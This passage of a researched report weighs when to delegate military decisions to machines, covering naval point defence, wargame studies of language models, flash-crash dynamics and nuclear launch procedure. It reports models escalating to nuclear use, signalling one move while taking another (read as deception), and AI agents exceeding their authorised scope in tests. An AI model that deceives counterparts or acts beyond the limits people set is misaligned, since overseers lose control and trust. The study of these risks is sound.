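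Other requirements still apply. Commanders must be able to limit an engagement to the time and area they intend, and the weapon must stop or ask the operator for input if it cannot stay within those limits. Operators need clear procedures for turning the weapon's functions on and off. The military must also test it in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.

Navies have accepted automatic defence for decades mainly because a human crew may not respond in time. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship's automatic Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

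The task is also easier than most military judgements, because few harmless objects fly towards a warship just above the waves at hundreds of metres per second. The gun's short range limits the damage from a mistake, and a correct shot at a missile kills nobody.

Mistakes still happen, usually when something friendly enters the area where the weapon may fire. During an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoy material that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target, though both crew members survived. The same problem was deadlier in the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, which involved an automatic mode designed for much emptier skies.

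This history supports automatic defence only where the limits set for it still suit the surroundings. It also includes little combat, because ships have rarely had to use these guns against real missiles.

### When delegation is worth the risk

Expected costs offer a simple rule for deciding what to delegate. Let *M* be the probability that the machine decides wrongly and *C* the cost of its error. Let *H* be the probability that a person decides wrongly and *K* the cost of that error. Let *T* be the probability that the person decides too late and *L* the cost of being late. Delegation is worthwhile if

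*M* × *C* < *H* × *K* + *T* × *L*

The last term is the only reason to give less authority to a slower but better judge. It can be very large for a ship under attack. A missile flying five metres above the sea comes into view of a radar 20 metres up when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, it arrives in about 90 seconds and covers the last two kilometres in less than seven.

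The table compares that missile with a retaliation that can wait. In the second case, a government believes that an enemy has attacked it, but its forces will survive and can respond just as well tomorrow as today. The numbers are invented, with the loss of the ship set at 100. Both columns assume that a person who decides in time makes half as many errors as the machine.

| | Incoming anti-ship missile | Retaliation that can wait |
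|---|---|---|
| Machine decides wrongly | 2% | 2% |
| Person decides wrongly | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of a wrong decision by either | 100 | 10,000 |
| Person decides too late | 30% | 1% |
| Cost of being late | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected cost with the machine** | **2** | **200** |
| **Expected cost with the person** | **31** | **101** |

The machine should decide for the ship but not for the government, although the machine and the person are equally accurate in both cases. For the ship, nearly all the harm from having a person decide comes from lateness. For the government, lateness adds only 1 to the total, while a mistaken retaliation could start a war against a country that had not attacked.

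Under the same rule, having a person approve everything is worse than either alternative, because it leaves the machine's errors in place and adds a delay. The expected loss for the ship becomes 2 + 30 = 32. The Cipher Brief calls this arrangement the worst of both options. It recommends either slowing or narrowing the task until review is real, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly.

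One objection to delegating is that nobody knows a machine's wartime error rate beforehand. This matters less for the ship, which should delegate even if the machine is wrong 30 percent of the time, because that is still below 31 percent. The retaliation decision should be delegated only if the machine is wrong less than 1.01 percent of the time.

Testing can show that a machine's error rate is below 31 percent far more easily than it can show that the rate is below 1.01 percent. A machine that was wrong 31 percent of the time would pass nine independent tests in a row less than one time in twenty, so nine faultless tests would be fairly good evidence that a machine does better. Meeting the same standard for 1.01 percent would take about 300 faultless tests. A navy can test a machine by firing practice missiles at an unmanned ship, but no government can stage 300 realistic nuclear crises,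 and language models' behaviour in simulated ones is a doubtful substitute.

Even good tests may not predict how a machine will perform against an enemy who looks for cases it gets wrong. Gallego suggests that an adversary could trick hastily fielded weapons into killing allied soldiers or local civilians, so that the host country closes its bases to American forces. People can be deceived too, but every ship with the same software may make the same mistake on the same day. Such a common-cause failure can make *C* much larger than *K*.

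The Pentagon may also be slow to learn what its error rates are. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks with operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody could correct an optimistic estimate of *M* once the fighting began.

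Commanders can reduce the risk of mistaken attacks by limiting how long an automatic mode stays on. Suppose a system mistakes one harmless object in 10,000 for a missile. If it stays on in a busy strait where 200 aircraft and boats pass each day, it will attack one by mistake about every 50 days. If the crew turns it on only for an hour while under attack, and five harmless objects pass in that time, the chance of a mistake is about one in 2,000. Rules for delegation should therefore cover the whole time the mode is on, not just each shot.

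### Costs beyond the target

The harm from a wrong shot also depends on politics. A mistake like the one aboard the Vincennes could start a war between two countries if it happened during a tense peace. In the ship example, delegation stops being worthwhile when the harm from a wrong shot exceeds 3,000, or 30 times the loss of the ship. At 3,000, the expected loss is 60 for both the machine and the person. A captain might reasonably use automatic mode in a war zone that airliners avoid and turn it off in a crowded strait during a crisis.

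Responsibility is harder to quantify. The White House memorandum keeps commanders accountable as AI develops, and The Cipher Brief adds that developers, testers and policymakers bear more of the responsibility when an operator cannot check the machine. This can work reasonably well for a defensive gun, because an officer turned it on and chose its limits, and an inquiry can examine whether those choices were sensible. With strategic delegation, an officer would have to approve a response to crises nobody had yet imagined, so it would be much less clear what the officer had agreed to.

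Some opponents would reject the rule even if everyone agreed on the numbers, because it is based only on outcomes and they believe a machine should never decide to kill a person. Automatic missile defence mostly avoids this objection because its intended targets are objects. The objection applies fully to a system that selects people as targets, however few mistakes it makes.

A more practical difficulty is that when one side delegates decisions to machines, this can change whether the other side would benefit from doing the same. Suppose two rivals each rely on people to decide whether to attack in a crisis. A wrong decision does 1,000 units of harm and a late one does 500. The machine and the person err as often as before, and people are too late 1 percent of the time. The expected harm is 20 units with a machine and 15 with a person, so each side does better with a person.

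Now suppose one side automates its attacks, which raises the other side's chance of being too late to 5 percent. If the second side keeps a person, its expected loss is now 10 + 25 = 35, so it automates too. Both sides end up with an expected loss of 20 instead of 15, before counting the harm each may suffer from the other's machine. The first side may have automated to gain an advantage, or only because it feared its rival would.

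People who say a state must match its rivals' speed are therefore right about the second side's choice, but their argument does not show that the first side should have automated. Their argument also applies much less to a gun that fires only at missiles close to a ship, since such a gun gives a rival little reason to act sooner. To avoid the worse result, both sides would have to leave the decision to attack with people, and each would need some assurance that the other had done so. That assurance is hard to provide when a software change that outsiders cannot see can remove people from that decision.

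## How AI systems perform in crisis simulations and against each other

Governments cannot test AI systems in real nuclear crises, so researchers have had language models lead imaginary countries in wargames and recorded the models' decisions. These wargames are the closest thing to a test of whether AI systems would handle a crisis better than people, but few have included people for comparison.

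### The studies of 2024 and 2025

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in 2024. They tested five models. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. The researchers scored each action by its severity. All five models escalated to some degree, even when the simulation began without conflict, and often drifted into arms races.

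Nuclear attacks were rare in the simulations. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reports that all five models were willing to recommend them, a stronger claim than the study's own summary makes. It also credits GPT-4 with the study's most quoted remark about nuclear weapons, "We have it! Let's use it." The remark came from GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers, so it is weak evidence about the models people normally use.

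Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues compared language models with people, which most of this research does not do. In their study, also published in 2024, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams. The teams first recommended rules of engagement and later, after the crisis had developed, a response. The researchers then had language models simulate teams facing the same choices.

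The people and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed considerably with details of the scenario. The results also depended on the model and on whether it wrote out a discussion between the players before deciding. These discussions were poor because the simulated players hardly ever disagreed. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions, so a staff could not rely on such a simulation to show how a particular opponent would behave.

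Nobody knows which response would have ended the crisis best, so a more aggressive one is not necessarily worse. But the study shows that models, at least those of 2024, cannot simply stand in for experienced people.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined what the models chose to attack, a question with clearer legal rules. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 led countries through 90 simulated crises in three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for the civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

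Drinkall compared general-purpose models with one another. The study did not test versions adapted for military use or compare the models with officers. The rise over time is still a reason for caution, because a military that tested a model only on single decisions would miss it.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The study that drew the most public attention, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, loosely based the two countries on the Cold War rivals. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

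Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals, a feared first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

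In every turn, each model went through three steps.

1. **Reflection.** It assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. **Decision.** It issued a public signal of what it would do and chose a private action, which could be different.

Both actions then took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a value that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The values in between included those for all-out conventional war (100), an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125), and a tactical nuclear strike on a military target (450).

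The side that chose the higher value generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or more, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

### What the 95 percent refers to

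Payne's paper reports 95 percent for two different results, each of which occurred in 20 of the 21 games. In one, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In the other, at least one side took an action with a value of 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has the milder result in its headline and quotes Payne on the more serious one. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported the more serious one.

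A whole game counted towards these results if either side took one such action, in a game that could last 40 turns, so neither result means that the models chose nuclear options "95% of the time", as Singer loosely puts it. The category of 450 or more also includes two options that are only threats, to destroy cities (850) and to launch a final strike (950). Payne notes three occasions when a side made such a threat when neither side had crossed the nuclear threshold, so the count of games with actual nuclear use may be slightly too high.

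The table shows Payne's percentages as counts. Each model played 13 games, but Payne counts its game against itself twice, once for each side, so the counts are out of 14.

| Highest level the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or more (tactical nuclear use) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 850 or more (threat to destroy cities) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

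Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which is 1,000 on the study's scale. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, when accidents raised its choices of 950 and 725. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make actions more severe and that the study's charts present the results as the models' own choices. Even counting the 46 accidents in the 21 games, at most 11 percent of any model's actions were at 450 or above. Claude may have avoided all-out nuclear war partly by luck, because an accident could have raised its threats from 850 to 1,000.

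The result is less dramatic after these corrections, but it still holds. In nearly every game at least one side used nuclear weapons, which no government has done since 1945, and the models mostly discussed doing so in terms of advantages and disadvantages. Opponents seldom backed down in response, de-escalating after 14 percent of nuclear actions by one of Payne's counts and 18 percent by another.

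### Deception and deadlines

Payne treats a gap between a model's signal and its action as a sign of deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At the middle levels, which involved nuclear weapons, it went further than it had signaled 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait".

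The game's design makes both findings harder to interpret. The game required a separate signal and action every turn, and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of this behaviour may have been a model playing its assigned part. According to Payne's step-by-step account of a turn, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, though elsewhere he describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the step-by-step account is right, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about that turn's move.

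The deadlines had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached 450 or more in all eight games with a deadline and in one of its five open-ended games, counting the one against itself. It was behind on the last turn of the race for minerals, and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a tactical strike and won.

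GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to expect restraint from it. In a territorial standoff with a 12-turn limit, Claude led by 3.98 points after 11 turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier unfulfilled threats as a sign of weakness. Claude noted that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behavior, but still predicted nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won outright. Claude had identified the danger but left it out of its forecast, a mistake that people also make.

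Chance is an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.2's change. If the type of game made no difference, a split as lopsided as one in five against eight in eight would occur only about once in 140 times. A bigger problem is that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The briefing for the first-strike scenario said that success required "decisive nuclear action", and the one for regime survival said that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. He mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which nothing enforced the deadline. This supports his interpretation, but he doesn't report those rounds in detail.

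Whichever cause mattered more, a military could not assume that a model that seemed cautious in calm tests would stay cautious in a crisis. It would need to test the model under the same deadlines and stakes faced by the people the model was meant to help or replace.

### How much the games prove

In about 660 choices, the models never chose any of the eight concessions (the options below zero), and they chose to return to their starting positions only 45 times. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made concessions hard for models to choose.

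The scoring offers a simpler explanation for part of it. A side that chose a lower value than its opponent usually lost territory, and territory decided who won. A game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. A player who cared only about winning would seldom concede under those rules. But the rules didn't determine every choice, since GPT-5.2 kept losing open-ended games through restraint. When it played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

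League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that models' goals matter most in whether they escalate. The analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave models a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models set their own aims and could describe any move. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations, and they avoided war again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

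Each version was run only a few times. League and Dawson's games also gave the models neither a set goal nor a menu of options, unlike Payne's, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated. League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing the goal and the menu separately. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the games. If goals turn out to be the main cause, that would not be entirely reassuring, because governments in a crisis have goals and would probably give them to an AI system.

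More runs would reduce random error, but averaging a thousand games by one model would leave that model's bias in place. League and Dawson also found that models sometimes repeated history when they should have responded to the situation. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before. A nuclear crisis offers no history of this kind to repeat, so a model might instead draw on Cold War strategy books, which discuss nuclear use at length.

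Payne's study had no human players. The critique *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* argues that the study therefore cannot support claims that models behave differently from people. The objection is fair, because people also escalate in wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) reports that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Games encourage players of any kind to act, and nobody dies in them. Real leaders may also be less restrained than the record since 1945 suggests, because nuclear crises have been few and luck may have helped in some of them.

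No government is known to let a language model choose whether to use nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody was giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already advised human strategists. Militaries are also trying models as stand-ins for an enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute ran with NATO defence attachés in November 2025 to explore whether AI could act as a realistic opponent.

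The more immediate risk is therefore that a model's tendencies shape the options people see. If a model never proposes a concession, a hurried staff may not consider one. None of these studies tested whether leaders would follow such advice, though in Tao's small experiment, nearly a third of the people whose AI had previously been reliable launched when it told them to.

These studies do not establish that AI systems would make worse decisions than people in a real crisis. But advocates of delegating strategic decisions to AI need evidence that it would make better ones, and the only comparison with experts does not provide it. All the studies also used models older than the best now available, which may perform better or worse in a crisis.

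### When fast automated systems meet

In Payne's games, each side waited for the other before taking its next turn. Real automated systems can respond to each other continuously, and two rules that are sensible separately can produce absurd results together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that a textbook about flies was on sale on Amazon for more than a million dollars. Two sellers were using software that set each price by the other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.27059 times its rival's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

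0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

The price doubled about every three rounds and reached $23.7 million before someone corrected it. The same reasoning applies whenever two sides react to each other. If one side's response is *k* times as strong as the other's action, and the other's reply is *j* times as strong as that response, the exchange grows when *kj* is greater than 1 and fades when it is less. Faster rounds leave people less time to notice. The booksellers' software completed about one round a day. At one round a second, a price of $100 would pass $23 million in less than a minute.

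The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case with serious consequences. The official account is a report by staff at the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

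High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, mostly to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers willing to hold the contracts remained. The contract's price fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

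At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pressure to sell eased, buyers returned, and the price stabilised and then recovered. The pause did not cover individual shares, many of which continued to fall. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

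People still dispute the causes of the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it by spoofing, which means placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. If his orders did contribute, the crash happened partly because someone deliberately misled automated systems, which an enemy in war would also try to do.

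In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, warned of a "flash war", in which the automated forces of two rivals react to each other and escalate before their commanders can intervene. Two countries' drones might be patrolling a disputed border, for example, when one misreads a manoeuvre and fires. The other side's systems fire back, and within minutes the governments face a battle that neither ordered.

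The comparison is weakest in how the Flash Crash ended. All the futures traders used one exchange, which could stop them all at once. Rival militaries have no shared authority that could do this, as Scharre himself stresses. A state could build a pause into its own forces, but it would be exposed if the other side kept firing. Military losses, such as a sunk ship, also can't be undone in the way that the exchanges could cancel bad trades afterwards.

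Other differences make a flash war less likely than a market crash. Ships and missiles take minutes or hours to move, and launchers run out of ammunition, so most fighting can't escalate as fast as trading. Fighting also usually eases when a weapon stops firing, whereas prices fell further when traders withdrew from the market. The danger is greatest where forces are already within range of each other and each side has delegated the decision to fire back. Cyber operations also lack most of these physical delays.

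*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame with human players that set the United States and its allies against China in a near future with widespread military AI. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. Because this was a single game in which people imagined how the machines would behave, it illustrates a possible path to war but doesn't show how likely that path is.

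The players' use of autonomy as a signal is the most worrying part, because it gives leaders a reason to delegate even when they don't expect the machine to make better decisions. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, adds that a leader in a crisis often needs to show both resolve and a willingness to hold fire. He expects such mixed signals to get lost when machines set the pace, though he describes his argument as mostly deductive. Singer points out that states hide what their military AI can do, so rival systems will probably interact for the first time in a live crisis.

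OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The rule for when delegation is worth the risk assumes that a machine stays within the limits people set, so agents like these need something outside the model to enforce those limits.

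## Deciding on nuclear launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule the order, according to a briefing by the Congressional Research Service. Officers have to obey only lawful orders, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation more often than to refusal. An incoming missile attack would leave hardly any time to consult or refuse.

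### From detection to order

Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command and former missile launch officer, reconstructed the sequence for a Russian attack with long-range missiles. The times in the table are his estimates, not official figures, and come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019).

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
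| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and connect advisers to a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
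| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check that the order is genuine |
| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair allows up to seven minutes, the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, says two or three at best. Blair's timeline suggests why they differ. His seven minutes overlap with the radar check, so a president who waits until minute 15 for that check has only two minutes left.

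The radar check matters because American procedure relies on two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, an approach the military calls "dual phenomenology" (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). A fault or trick of the light that causes a false reading from an infrared satellite should not also cause one from a radar.

*Launch under attack* means firing after sensors have confirmed an attack but before the warheads land. Many writers use *launch on warning* for much the same thing. Jerome Wiesner, soon to be President Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out in 1959 that early detection would let the United States fire its missiles before it lost them. Records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, show that the Carter and Reagan administrations made launch under attack an option in the nuclear war plan.

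Only the missiles in silos have to be launched this quickly. In Blair's timeline, the submarines launch after the Russian warheads have begun to land, and bombers based in the United States strike 8 to 12 hours after the attack begins. A president who waited would therefore lose the silo missiles but could still retaliate, as long as orders could get through. But if the first warheads killed the president or cut communications, the surviving submarines might never receive an order.

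Critics of launch under attack say it could turn a false warning into a nuclear war. Its defenders reply that the president can always choose to wait, and that an enemy who expects a prompt response will find a first strike less attractive. In a study commissioned by Congress, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) recommended keeping the option. They also judged American nuclear forces "highly survivable", which weakens the case for ever using the option.

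The shortage of time is inherent once missiles are in the air, but governments helped create it by putting missiles in fixed silos and planning to fire them early. More governments may now plan to fire early. The encyclopedia article *Launch on warning* cites a 2024 report in which the Pentagon said that China was moving towards this posture.

### Faster and stealthier weapons

A submarine attack from near the American coast, a threat that dates from the Cold War, could arrive in about 15 minutes. If each step in Blair's timeline took as long as before, the president would finish the briefing at minute 10 and would have to give the order at once, with no time to deliberate, for the first silo missiles to leave by minute 15.

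Newer weapons may also shorten the decision window. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, separates from it, then glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at up to 20 times the speed of sound. Singer argues that such weapons cut the window from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. He acknowledges that they fly no faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but says they leave less time because they can steer around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them.

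Technical studies give reasons to doubt that hypersonic glide vehicles would shorten the warning of an attack. In 2020 Cameron Tracy and David Wright modelled the flight of a glide vehicle and found that it would not arrive sooner than a ballistic missile on a low trajectory. The rocket that launches it is as hot as any other, so satellites should detect the launch within about the first minute. Tracy and Wright calculated that satellites could also track much of the glide.

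The radar check is more vulnerable. A ballistic warhead climbs hundreds of kilometres into space, where distant radars can detect it. A ground radar can detect an object 40 kilometres up only within about 800 kilometres, and an object moving at 20 times the speed of sound covers that distance in a little over two minutes. The first warning would come as early as before, but the president might have to decide without independent confirmation by radar.

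A hypersonic cruise missile, which has an engine and stays in the atmosphere, might strike six minutes after launch, according to a RAND engineer quoted by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*. At five times the speed of sound, it would travel about 540 kilometres in that time. The nearest American silos, in Montana, are roughly 1,000 kilometres from the open Pacific. Such a missile would be far more dangerous to Washington than to the silos, and Chambers and colleagues accordingly name an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time.

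Stealthy cruise missiles could remove the warning altogether. Blair thought that sensors would probably fail to detect such missiles at any point in their flight if they were launched from submarines off the coast, in which case leaders could not order a launch before impact, however fast they could decide.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet strike appeared on screens at NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack), the Pentagon, and the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert within minutes. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in a now-declassified memo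 that such alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

Early on 3 June 1980, screens in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers rose and fell without pattern, different command posts received reports of different attacks, and the sensors detected no missiles. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines with messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent computer chip had been changing some of the zeros to twos. The fault recurred three days later.

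Robert Gates, later defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Historians are unsure which false alarm this was.

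In the third case, on the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than a month earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, though it was too early for them to do so. He also cited a gut feeling, and said he had been only about 50 percent sure. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

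In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Russia's mission to the United Nations had taken the opposite view in 2006, saying that neither side would have launched on the evidence of a single system. The mission had an interest in sounding reassuring, but Petrov could not order a launch, and several people above him would also have had to believe the alarm. His doubt removed one step toward war, but nobody can know whether it was decisive.

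On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. Russian radar operators saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Moscow weeks before, but the radar crew had not received the notice. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has questioned whether the incident came close to a launch.

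### What the false alarms prove

These cases are weaker evidence that a human in the loop prevents nuclear war than many people assume. In 1979 and 1980, officers resolved the alarms mainly by following procedure, which required them to check with the sensors. In 1995, operators followed a track until it was heading out to sea. A computer could make either check. Only Petrov clearly went beyond what his instruments showed, and even he was partly reasoning about whether the radars agreed.

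These cases are also a selected sample, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. An October 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater gives a fuller count. In the 18 months to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible missile threats, and four others at a more serious level. They correctly dismissed every alarm. But even if people wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 200, they would still have almost an even chance of dismissing all 151 correctly.

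The record also contains no real attacks, so nobody knows how often people would dismiss one. A duty officer who rejected every alarm would have been right every time so far. Advocates of human control can fairly say that people have never launched by mistake, but this does not show that they would recognise a real attack.

### How much one warning is worth

Suppose that one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, and that a sensor used to check alerts confirms 99 percent of real ones and 1 percent of false ones. Out of 100,000 alerts, 100 are real, and the sensor confirms 99 of them. It also confirms 999 of the 99,900 false alerts. Even with a sensor this accurate, the chance that a confirmed alert is real is therefore 99 in 1,098, or about 9 percent.

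In general, if *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *d* the share of real attacks that the sensors all confirm, and *f* the share of harmless alerts that they all confirm,

P(attack is real) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. If the two share some causes of error, the common-cause formula from the section on accidents gives *f*.

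| Sensors that report an attack | Real attacks confirmed, per 100,000 alerts | False alarms confirmed | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two, fully independent | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two, a tenth of false alarms share a cause | 98 | 108 | 48% |
| Three, with the same shared cause | 97 | 100 | 49% |
| Two, half of false alarms share a cause | 98 | 502 | 16% |

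If the same cause has even a small chance of triggering false alarms in two excellent sensors, then when both report an attack, the chance that it is real is at most even, and a third sensor hardly helps. If one independent sensor reports an attack and the other, which should have seen it, does not, the chance of an attack returns to one in 1,000. This is why checking with the radar and satellite stations resolved the 1979 alarm so quickly.

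The figures are invented to illustrate what a president gains by waiting for radar data. A glide vehicle that stays below the radar horizon could leave the president with only the evidence in the first row.

AI could make warnings either more reliable or less reliable. If software cut one sensor's false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a warning from that sensor alone would mean a 50 percent chance of attack. But if engineers passed the infrared and radar data through the same model, an error in that model could corrupt both readings, as in the last row. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train such models on simulated attacks. That objection applies more to judging whether launches amount to an attack than to recognising a launch, because missile tests and space launches provide real data on rocket exhaust.

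The result also depends on what leaders believed before the alarm. If they thought that one alert in ten would be real, a single sensor's warning would raise the chance of a real attack to 92 percent. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders expect an attack and would find a warning from the same faulty chip far more convincing.

### Perimeter

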